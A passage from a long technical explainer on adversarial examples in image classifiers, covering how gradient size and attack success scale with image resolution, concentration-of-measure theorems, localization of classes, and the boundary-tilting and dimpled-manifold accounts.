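The theorem assumes that weights have an average of zero and the usual starting variance, that different layers are independent, and that weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights, which is only approximately true. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

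An attacker has to change each value by the winning label's lead divided by the L1 norm of the lead's gradient. With a lead of 3 and a norm of 28, that is 0.107, or 27 grey levels. If the norm is 388 instead, 2 levels are enough. The gradient's L2 norm does not depend on d, because the squares of its d entries are each about 1/d and add up to about 1. So the L2 distance to the boundary stays the same as the image grows, while the RMS change falls as 1/√d.

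For an increase from 784 to 150,528 values, which is 192-fold, the three accounts make very different predictions:

| Assumption | Clean score | Shift for a fixed ε | Change needed per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and clean score stay the same size (Goodfellow and colleagues) | same | 192 times larger | 192 times smaller |
| Clean score grows with the image (Tanay and Griffin) | 192 times larger | 192 times larger | same |
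| Random starting weights (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | same | 14 times larger | 14 times smaller |

A network can have large gradients without being easy to fool. Multiplying all its final scores by ten makes their gradients ten times larger, but it also multiplies the winning label's lead by ten, so the network assigns the same labels as before and is no easier to attack. Tests on trained networks therefore need to measure how often attacks succeed as well as how large the gradients are.

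### What survives training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of adjustable weights. They also spread out the filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image, so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture at every size.

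The attack took repeated gradient steps and could change each value by at most 0.08% of the full range, or about a fifth of a grey level. The experiment shows how vulnerability varies with image size, but it did not produce usable altered files, because an 8-bit file cannot store changes that small.

After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images still followed the square-root law, growing in proportion to √d. As the images got larger, the attack could also change the label of a larger share of them. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the smallest, so by this law the norm should be eight times as large. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size.

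The gradients grew on test images, but on the images the networks had trained on, they shrank during most of the training and ended up independent of image size, even without any defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks may fall back on something like their initial random behaviour. With long training, accuracy on test images kept improving slowly, but the networks became much easier to attack.

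Adversarial training made the networks' vulnerability depend less on image size. Strong enough training removed the dependence, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall. At any given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as though they had first shrunk each picture back to 32 by 32 pixels.

This helps reconcile these results with those of Tanay and Griffin, who saw no effect of size. Enlarging a picture by copying pixels adds no information, so a network could average each block of copies and classify the small image. An attacker would then need the same change per pixel as before. The regularised linear classifier of 3s and 7s behaved nearly this way, because its weights were a smooth enlargement of the original ones, but the ordinary convolutional networks did not. So extra pixels make a classifier easier to fool only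 if it responds to patterns that cancel out when each block is averaged.

Building averages into the network also helps. Many networks shrink the image between layers by applying their filters only at every second position. Average pooling instead replaces each small block with its mean. This shrinks the gradient because averaging four values gives each a weight of 1/4, while a random starting weight for four inputs would be about 1/2. According to the theory, a network that reduces the whole image to one position entirely through averaging should have gradients that don't depend on image size.

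Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each design. The networks with average pooling were about as accurate as the others and harder to fool, though by less than the theory predicted. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training. The theorem describes these networks well only before training.

Copied pixels add no real detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, both at 256 by 256 pixels and shrunk to smaller sizes. After ordinary training, vulnerability again rose with image size. After adversarial training, however, classifiers achieved a better combination of accuracy and resistance to attack on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. High resolution can therefore help a classifier that has learned to use the additional detail safely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026),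 in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, also found that attacks became easier as resolution increased, but they leave open whether image geometry or network design is responsible.

### A 2026 theorem on convolutional networks

A large gradient at an image doesn't guarantee that a small attack will succeed, because the gradient might shrink before the image reaches the decision boundary. A series of theorems rules this out for networks with random weights. The first covered only fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the results to convolutional networks of any width, including those with ReLUs. The proof shows that a nearby adversarial example exists but gives no method for finding one, and the distance it guarantees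 is not the shortest possible.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved on both points for a narrower group of networks. They consider a network that outputs a single number and picks one of two labels by its sign. They proved that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step changes the sign with at least 95% probability over the random choice of weights. The step's L2 length is bounded by a constant that depends on the network's design but not on the number of pixels.

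If most of the input values are well away from zero, the length of the input grows as √n, so the perturbation is about 1/√n as long as the input. No theorem of this kind could give a much smaller bound, because changing the output of even a linear classifier with random weights usually takes a perturbation of about that relative size.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output has an absolute value of at most a constant a, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If a is 3 and C is 1, for example, the gradient keeps a length of at least 2/3 within a distance of 6. Following it downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least 6 · 2/3 = 4, enough to turn an output of 3 negative. In this simpler version of the proof, the attacker follows the gradient continuously. Daniely and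 Mehalel do further work to show that a single step also succeeds.

The theorem does not cover every convolutional network. The number of layers must stay fixed as the image grows. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be smooth, so ReLUs don't qualify but smooth versions of them do. The number of channels, meaning the number of values stored at each position in a layer, must not increase much from one layer to the next. It must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, even in the input.

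These last conditions are hard to meet for photographs. A colour image has three channels, and the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues go from 3 channels to 64 in the first layer. The theorem probably does not apply to networks of that shape. The relative bound of 1/√n is also a poor fit for MNIST if black counts as 0, because most of a digit image is black. The bound on the absolute L2 distance does not have this problem.

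Above all, the weights are random, so the network has not learned to recognise anything. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single gradient step also fools networks trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that some trained two-layer networks are also approximately linear and have adversarial examples, but for a particular artificial distribution of data. Neither result shows how far a network trained on real photographs keeps the geometry of a random one.

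### How much of the gap image size explains

All else being equal, the square-root law predicts the same L2 distance for digits and photographs, and a smaller RMS change for images with more values. The table compares this prediction with Carlini and Wagner's measurements from 2016 and 2017.

| Comparison | Increase in number of values | Predicted fall in RMS change | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
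| MNIST to CIFAR-10 (2017) | 3.9 times | 2.0 times | 24 times |
| MNIST to CIFAR-10 (2016) | 3.9 times | 2.0 times | 11 times |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet (2016) | 87 times | 9.3 times | 3.2 times |

The measurements show a large drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and a small one from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the opposite of what the law predicts. In 2017 measurements, the mean L2 distance fell from 2.05 on MNIST to 0.169 on CIFAR-10, though under the law it should have stayed the same. Even the original linear argument, in which the change needed is inversely proportional to the number of values, predicts only a 3.9-fold fall in the RMS change between these two datasets.

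These mismatches don't refute the law, because the datasets and classifiers differed in more than image size. For example, the winning label may have had a larger lead on digits. But the law holds only when everything else is equal, so it cannot account for most of the gap between digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The number of pixels could still affect whether people see an attack. A smaller change per pixel makes an attack harder to see only if the visibility threshold per pixel falls by less than the change does, or not at all. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat that threshold as constant. They reason that natural images have similar statistics at every resolution, so a fixed change per pixel keeps the ratio of image strength to perturbation strength the same. They acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of how fine a pattern is.

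Adding up many small changes explains how a perturbation of less than one grey level can fool a classifier, and why random noise of the same size usually doesn't. It explains much less about why digits are so hard to attack. If the square-root law applies, image size accounts for a factor of about 2 between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the remaining factor of 5 to 12 must come from the content of the images or from what the classifiers learned.

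## How widely a class of images is spread

Image size leaves most of the gap between digits and CIFAR-10 photographs unexplained, and the variety of images within each class may explain some of it. Handwritten 7s resemble one another closely and occupy a small part of the space of possible images, while photographs of dogs spread over more of it. Several theorems about adversarial examples imply that if a class spreads widely enough, nearly all its images lie close to a decision boundary. This holds for any classifier when the theorems' assumptions are met, whereas the square-root law described networks with random weights and might not apply to a better network.

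### Half a sphere and its surroundings

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set of substantial volume. A sphere is the simplest example. If the southern half of a globe is expanded to include every point within a tenth of the globe's radius, measured along the surface, it covers 55% of the globe. On Earth, the edge of this region would be about 640 kilometres north of the equator.

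The same construction works on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. After adding a margin of ε, the enlarged half covers at least this share of the surface:

1 − 0.63 · exp(−(n − 1) · ε²/2)

In 784 dimensions, the number of pixel values in an image of a digit, a margin of 0.1 covers at least 98.7%. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the same margin covers all but about one part in 7 million.

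This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. In 784 dimensions it is typically about 0.036, so most of the northern half lies within 0.1 of the equator.

No region that covers half the sphere grows less than a half-sphere does when we add the same margin. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied this to classifiers in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* Suppose a classifier gives the label "7" to at most half of the sphere. The other labels together cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within a short distance of a point with one of those labels. That includes nearly every point labelled "7", unless the real 7s are among the few exceptions.

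### The theorem for images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill an n-dimensional cube of volume 1, not a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues considered an image drawn at random from one class. They proved that the classifier either already mislabels it or gives a different label after some change of L2 length at most ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

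Their published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a slip and took the weaker version above from the proof.

U is the highest density of the class in the cube, relative to the density of pure random noise. Noise has a U of 1, the lowest possible value. A class that fills only a fraction V of the cube has an average density of 1/V within that fraction, so its U is at least 1/V.

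With U = 1 and a distance of 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. That distance corresponds to an RMS change of 9 grey levels in a digit, 4.6 in a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.7 in a 224 by 224-pixel colour photograph. So for equal U, the change per value shrinks as 1/√n, as in the square-root law.

The proof assumes that the region the classifier labels "dog" covers at most half of the cube, so the rest covers at least half. Expanding the rest by a margin of ε leaves only the "safe" images, which are labeled "dog" and keep that label under any change of length up to ε. The proof must then show that the safe images have very little volume.

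For this, Shafahi and colleagues use a result about the bell curve. Drawing n numbers independently from a standard bell curve and replacing each with its percentile, written as a value between 0 and 1, gives a point that is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube. The replacement shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), or about 40%, of its original length, because the bell curve's height never exceeds that value. Moving the original numbers by a distance of up to √(2π) · ε therefore moves the point in the cube by at most ε.

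In the space of the original numbers, regions with a flat boundary grow most slowly when a margin is added around them. If such a region covers half the space, adding a margin of width z leaves less than exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)) of the probability outside. Substituting √(2π) · ε for z gives exp(−πε²)/(2πε), an upper bound on the volume of the safe images. Since the density of the class never exceeds U, the chance of drawing a safe image is at most U times that bound.

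### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on four conditions:

- The class has a highest density, and U is not too large.
- The classifier gives the label to at most half of the cube. Only one label can break this condition.
- The classifier labels every possible image, including noise. One that may answer "don't know" could leave most of the cube unlabelled, although an attacker could still push images into the unlabelled part.
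- The attacker's limit is on L2 distance. The theorem guarantees little for the small L-infinity limits that experimenters use.

A classifier that checks only whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey illustrates the last condition. If an attacker may change each value by at most 8 grey levels, the attack works only when that pixel is within 8 levels of mid-grey, even if the attacker can also change thousands of other pixels.

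Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version of this result for attacks that change only a few values, each by any amount. For noise images with 784 values, changing 65 values (about 8%) is enough to fool any classifier on 99% of the images in a class, under the same conditions. For noise images with 150,528 values, changing about 900 (0.6%) is enough.

The condition on U matters most, because U can be enormous. If a class uses only half the range of each pixel value, it fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is at least 2ⁿ. The lower bound on the probability then stays below zero until the RMS change reaches about 120 grey levels, whatever the image size.

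MNIST digits do not meet the condition, because at least 384 pixels of every image are exactly 0, so a class of digits has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding slight random noise to each pixel, which gives the class some volume. But if the noise raises each blank pixel by up to one grey level, those 384 pixels alone make U at least 255³⁸⁴. The theorem then gives no guarantee for L2 distances below about 26, and the greatest possible distance between two images of that size is 28.

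Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to this approach for a similar reason. Real images are spread unevenly over the cube, and the unevenness grows with resolution because neighbouring pixels become more alike. They argue that higher resolution should help a classifier, so the problem is probably in the classifiers.

### Digits enlarged by repeating pixels

Shafahi and colleagues showed that increasing the number of pixels does not necessarily make a class of images easier to attack. They enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a 28 by 28 image into a 56 by 56 one.

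They then proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change the per-pixel limit on the best possible classifier. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within an L2 distance of ε for some share of the images, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least that share. The converse also holds. An enlarged digit has b² times as many pixels, so a distance of bε is the same RMS change as ε in the original.

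To prove one direction, we can use any classifier of enlarged digits on small ones by enlarging them first. By assumption, a change of length ε to a small digit fools this combination. Enlarging the altered digit turns the change into one of length bε, so a change of that length fools the original classifier. For the other direction, we can use any classifier of small digits on large ones by averaging each block first. Averaging reduces a change of length bε to at most ε, so if the change fools this combination, the reduced change fools the original classifier.

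In terms of the theorem for the cube, enlarging the digits raises U exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the additional dimensions.

After ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the network for the original digits. After adversarial training, the L2 distance needed to fool the networks grew with image size, as the theorem requires. The curve showing how many digits an attack succeeded on at each distance was about twice as wide at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and twice as wide again at 112 by 112. Ordinary training therefore left the networks well short of the best possible robustness, even though Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier of enlarged digits needed no special training to keep the change per pixel constant.

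The adversarially trained networks also withstood nearly all attacks up to a certain distance, then failed quickly beyond it. The theorem for the cube implies such a sharp transition, so Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit for digits, though a network can fail abruptly for other reasons.

### Digits and photographs of equal size

Enlarged digits can also be compared with photographs of almost the same size. A digit of 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 values, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. Both datasets have ten labels. Shafahi and colleagues still found the CIFAR-10 classifier much easier to fool, with and without adversarial training.

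This is the clearest evidence that the number of values cannot explain the gap between digits and small photographs. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the gap to image complexity. In MNIST, neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy a small part of the cube and U is large. Photographs vary more, which should make U smaller and bring more images close to a boundary.

However, they did not measure U for either dataset, and the datasets differ in more than complexity. The photographs have colour and no blank border, and they are harder to classify even without an attack. The comparison also uses particular trained networks, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain with the best possible classifiers. Image complexity could explain the result, but so could a difference in what the networks learned.

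### Measuring concentration in real images

A more direct test measures how many images must lie close to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of clean digits, which fall in its error region, the part of the cube where it gives wrong labels. An attacker can fool it on every digit within ε of that region. If the dataset is highly concentrated, any region containing 1% of the images would lie close to most of the others. Some regions have few neighbours when the dataset is less concentrated, and a classifier that made its mistakes there would resist most attacks.

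In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for such isolated regions. For L-infinity limits, they drew a box around each dense cluster of training images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then enlarged this region by ε and counted the test images inside the enlarged region. For L2 limits, they built the error region from balls centred on training images.

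The table compares their results with those of robust classifiers from other papers. The last column shows the share of images that would be vulnerable if a classifier made its mistakes only in the region they found.

| Dataset | Largest change | Errors on clean images | Errors under attack, trained classifier | Errors under attack, region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77 grey levels per value | 1.2% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
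| MNIST | L2 distance of 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per value | 12.7% | 53.0% | 29.2% |

The regions contained slightly more clean images than the trained classifiers mislabelled, so the comparison does not favour the regions. On digits with L-infinity changes, the trained classifier comes close to the estimated limit. In the other two cases, it makes many more errors than concentration requires. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial examples.

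A better search can only strengthen this conclusion, because it may find a region with even fewer neighbours. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) tried regions made up of everything on one side of a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 grey levels, the estimated share of photographs that a classifier could in principle get right under attack rose from about 82% to above 93%. Adversarially trained classifiers at the time managed much less, so Prescott and colleagues reject concentration as the main cause.

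Neither paper shows how to train a classifier that makes its mistakes only in the chosen region, and doing so may be impossible in practice. If it is, the reason would be a limit on learning rather than the spread of the images.

The first set of estimates suggests that photographs are more concentrated than digits. On MNIST, allowing changes of up to 26 grey levels enlarged an error region from 1.2% of the test images to 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 16 levels enlarged one from 5.3% to 28.8%. But part of this difference may come from the search method. At 8 levels, switching from boxes to flat boundaries cut the CIFAR-10 figure from about 18% to below 7%, so boxes had been a poor way to find isolated regions among photographs.

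### Classes that fill almost no volume

Localization is the confinement of a class to a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that no robust classifier can exist without it. (They call it concentration, but it is a different property from concentration of measure.)

If a classifier withstands changes of length ε, the images of a class must lie at least ε inside the region with their label. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is near its boundary. Removing a layer 0.01 thick from every face of a cube of side 1 leaves 94% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about a ten-millionth in 784 dimensions. So at least one class must fit almost entirely into a tiny volume.

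Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class is localized and the classes are far enough apart. Localization alone is not enough because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. If few images of one class come within 2ε of the region that holds another, a classifier can assign each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region.

They also constructed an example on the sphere in which a flat boundary separates two classes robustly. One class is concentrated so tightly around a single point that its density has no upper limit, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. U is infinite for the concentrated class, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing in this case.

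Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested in 2026 whether real classes are localized. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each class, they turned the axes to follow its principal components and found the smallest box that contained all its images. They then computed

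λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

so that the volume is exp(−λn). The average side of the box, in the sense of a geometric mean, is exp(−λ). The table gives the average λ for the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

If λ were constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with the number of values. Here λ grows, so the volume shrinks even faster. For VegSeed, the average side of the box falls from 0.45 at the smallest size to 0.05 at the largest.

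For VegSeed images at 64 by 64 pixels with three colours, n is 12,288 and λ is 1.82. The volume is exp(−22,364), or about 10⁻⁹⁷¹³, so U is at least 10⁹⁷¹³. Fooling the most robust network on 90% of these images took an L2 distance of up to 2.86. At that distance, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is about 4 · 10⁻¹³. Multiplying it by U gives about 10⁹⁷⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees only that the probability of an adversarial example is at least −10⁹⁷⁰⁰, which is true of every classifier because probabilities can't be negative. The guarantee rises above zero only at an RMS change of about 194 grey levels, which would destroy the picture.

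The estimate of the volume is rough. This way of measuring a box requires more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 variants of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. These variants probably vary less than 30,000 different photographs would, which makes the estimated box too small. But the average side of the box would have to be at least about 0.998 for the theorem to apply at a distance of 2.86, and the estimate of 0.16 is too far below that for any plausible error to explain the difference.

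Localization doesn't show that robust classifiers exist for these images, because nobody has a practical way to test whether the classes are far enough apart. Much of the shrinkage is also common to the whole dataset. At 64 by 64 pixels, λ is 1.35 for all VegSeed images together, compared with an average of 1.82 for single classes. The boxes are therefore small mostly because all these images are smooth and similar, not because each kind of seed has its own region.

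### The same pictures at four resolutions

Since the theorem gives no information about these images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how easily networks are fooled at different image sizes. They shrank the original pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Unlike enlarged digits, the larger versions contain real detail that the smaller ones lack.

The experiments used four network designs. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. The fourth design added a small classifier to CLIP, a large network trained to match images with text. Each design was prepared in four ways: with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with two defences that clean up the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by AI-based noise removal. Four designs, four preparations and four sizes make 64 networks per dataset, or 192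 in all.

The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed, which kept the perturbation close to the smallest it could find. The mean squared error (MSE) of an altered image is the average squared change in its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported the MSE that was enough to change its label for 90% of the test images it had labelled correctly.

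The RMS change in grey levels is 255 times the square root of the MSE. For VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels, the MSE is 0.000667 and its square root is 0.0258, which gives a change of 6.6 grey levels. The table shows the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 levels | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 15 times |
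| Food-30 | 4.5 levels | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 levels | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 22 times |

As the pictures got larger, a smaller change was enough to fool even the best-defended network. The individual networks followed the same trend, with a few small exceptions. On VegSeed, the change shrank from more than 6 grey levels to about 1.5. The lowest visibility threshold in the brightness formula is 3 grey levels, so higher resolution could turn a visible attack into an invisible one, if that formula applies to these patterns.

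The largest pictures had 39 times as many values as the smallest, so under the square-root law the RMS change should have fallen by a factor of 6.25. It fell by a factor of 3.9 on VegSeed, 2.4 on Food-30 and 4.7 on ResynthDB.

Part of the steep fall on VegSeed comes from comparing different networks, since EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell by a factor of 5.6 on VegSeed, about the same as on Food-30. On ResynthDB, the fall was much steeper for some networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a classifier has to rely on weak cues, such as the faint traces an image generator leaves.

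Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change than causing any wrong label, but the change needed also shrank as image size increased. On VegSeed, the RMS change, averaged over the possible target labels, fell from 12.9 grey levels at 64 pixels to 2.5 at 400. This was about twice the change needed to cause any wrong label at 64 pixels, and one and a half times at 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not mention rounding the altered images to whole grey levels, so some of their attacks might not work once saved in an ordinary 8-bit file. For the network based on CLIP, without a defence, the RMS change on the largest ResynthDB pictures was only 0.06 grey levels. At least 98% of the values must therefore have changed by less than half a level, and rounding would return them to their original levels. An attacker could try to find a perturbation of similar length that changes about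 1,500 of the 480,000 values by one full level, but the experiment does not show that this would work. Rounding is less of a concern for the trend at the smaller sizes, because the changes there were mostly larger than one level for the defended networks.

### Why higher resolution hurt these networks

Enlarging digits by repeating pixels left the limit per pixel unchanged, while higher resolution made the photographs in the 2026 experiment easier to attack. These results are compatible because the theorem on enlarged digits concerns the best possible classifier, whereas the 2026 experiment tested 192 trained networks. Networks trained on digits in the ordinary way also became easier to fool as the images grew.

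Half of the argument about enlarged digits also applies to real photographs. A classifier of large pictures can average blocks of pixels and pass the smaller picture to a classifier trained on small pictures. Averaging never increases the RMS size of a perturbation, so fooling the combined classifier takes at least as large an RMS change as fooling the small one. On VegSeed, a network that shrank the 400-pixel pictures to 64 pixels this way should withstand changes of about 6.6 grey levels, while the best network trained at 400 pixels withstood only 1.7. The shrinking network would usually be less accurate on clean pictures, because networks for small pictures were generally less accurate.

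Higher resolution therefore cannot lower the limit on robustness for photographs, at least if we accept the small classifier's accuracy. The trained networks became easier to fool because they used the added detail in a fragile way.

The adversarial training may have contributed to this. Its attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that is the L2 length of each step, as is usual, no perturbation in training was longer than 2. That is an RMS change of 4.6 grey levels in a picture 64 pixels square, but only 0.7 in one 400 pixels square. The training would then have been much weaker per value for the large pictures.

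The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so they received the same number of values whatever the picture's original size. Without any defence, the MSE needed to fool them still fell about tenfold on VegSeed and more than sixfold on Food-30 as the pictures got larger. An attacker who controls a larger picture can draw finer patterns, which explains some of the fall up to 224 pixels. But the MSE kept falling from 256 to 400 pixels, where the networks received no additional detail. If the resizing software reads only a few pixels for each one it outputs, an attacker can leave the others nearly untouched, which lowers the average change without making the networks more sensitive.

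Other experiments that changed the resolution had mixed results. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports that networks that distinguish dogs from churches became easier to fool as the photographs grew from 64 to 320 pixels per side. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes the same general trend for resized images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Under most attacks, however, robustness was also poor when the images were very small.

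Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that a moderate increase in resolution can even improve robustness. They trained networks adversarially on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at other sizes without retraining. When an attack could change each value by up to 4 grey levels, one of their best networks correctly classified 53.0% of attacked photographs at 192 pixels per side, 56.1% at 224, 57.3% at 256 and 56.6% at 320.

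The benefit was smaller against stronger attacks. With changes of up to 8 grey levels, accuracy rose from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 31.0% at 256, then dropped to 27.9% at 320. When Singh and colleagues limited the L2 distance instead and kept the allowed change per pixel constant, the gains were marginal. Larger images give an attacker more values to change, but they also contain more of what the network needs to recognise the object. For these networks, the two effects nearly balanced.

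## Directions in which the data never vary

Higher resolution made trained networks easier to fool even though it didn't have to, so ordinary training seems to leave them sensitive to changes that don't help them recognise anything. One explanation involves the data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface that researchers assume a dataset's images lie near. Training determines the decision boundary only where there are training images. Elsewhere it can run almost anywhere, including very close to every image, without causing mistakes on clean images.

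### A boundary that tilts

Suppose every image has two pixels. The first has a grey level of 78 in one class and 178 in the other, and the second is always 128. All the data then lie on a line in a two-dimensional space. Two classifiers pick the label by the sign of a score:

score A = first − 128

score B = (first − 128) + 10 · (second − 128)

The extra term in score B is zero for every real image, so the two classifiers give identical results in any test on clean images. Boundary A crosses the line of data at a right angle, and an attacker has to change the first pixel by 50 levels to reach it. Boundary B runs almost parallel to the line, and changing the second pixel by 5 levels is enough to reach it. If 100 constant pixels, each with a weight of 1, replaced the second pixel, the attacker would need to change each by only half a level.

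Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and they calculated how many labels a tilt changes. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, the share is

(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan(new angle)) − arctan(r · tan(old angle))]

where r is the spread of the data in the direction of the tilt, divided by their spread across the untilted boundary. With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings a typical image about six times closer to the boundary. With r = 0, as in the two-pixel example, no labels change.

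They then trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with seven levels of regularisation. They measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. The classifiers with the weakest regularisation made almost no errors on the training digits but more errors on new ones, and their weights looked like random noise.

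These classifiers tilted along directions in which the digits vary slightly, but never along the roughly 145 directions in which they don't vary at all. A direction without variation can't help a classifier fit its training images, so this method of training doesn't tilt the classifier along it. Such a classifier is therefore vulnerable to adversarial changes along the directions with slight variation.

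Rescaling the data can make the tilt extreme. When Tanay and Griffin first scaled all principal components to the same variance, the classifier still mislabelled only 1.5% of new digits, but a perturbation with an L2 length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its labels. An 8-bit file can't store such a small change, but raising a suitable corner pixel by one grey level would probably change the label too. An attack on a digit can therefore be invisible even when the classifier is accurate on clean digits, so the digits alone don't explain the large changes in the 2017 experiments.

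### The dimpled manifold model

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks tilt their boundaries in a similar, curved way. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how this might happen in two phases of training. First, the boundary moves close to the manifold and follows its shape. Then it bends into shallow dimples, so that it passes below the training images of one class and above those of the other.

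Suppose the manifold is a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with images of cats and dogs scattered over it. A vertical wall winding between the cats and dogs would separate them, with a wide margin where they are far apart. A network could also separate them with a second, nearly horizontal sheet that dips just under each cat and rises just over each dog. Shallow dips are easier to learn than a winding wall, and they are enough to separate the classes if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. But then a small vertical change to an image also changes its label.

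Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in two dimensions, and again on points in a plane in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. This is weaker evidence for the first phase because the boundary was already close before training, as the theorems on random networks would suggest.

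In this model, adversarial training adds training images shifted off the manifold, which forces the network to make the dimples deeper.

### Attacks on and off the manifold

An on-manifold attack changes an image only in directions in which real images vary, and an off-manifold attack changes it only in directions perpendicular to those. To separate the two sets of directions, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They found the local directions of the manifold by changing each number in the code slightly and measuring how the reconstruction changed. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet.

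They first split ordinary attacks into the two parts. The percentages for squared length below come from their average length ratios.

| Dataset | On-manifold share of squared length, attack | Same share, random direction | On-manifold share of the attack's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2% |

The attacks are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any direction when the manifold has few dimensions. On MNIST, the attacks lean towards the manifold more than random directions do. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear classifier can label digits well.

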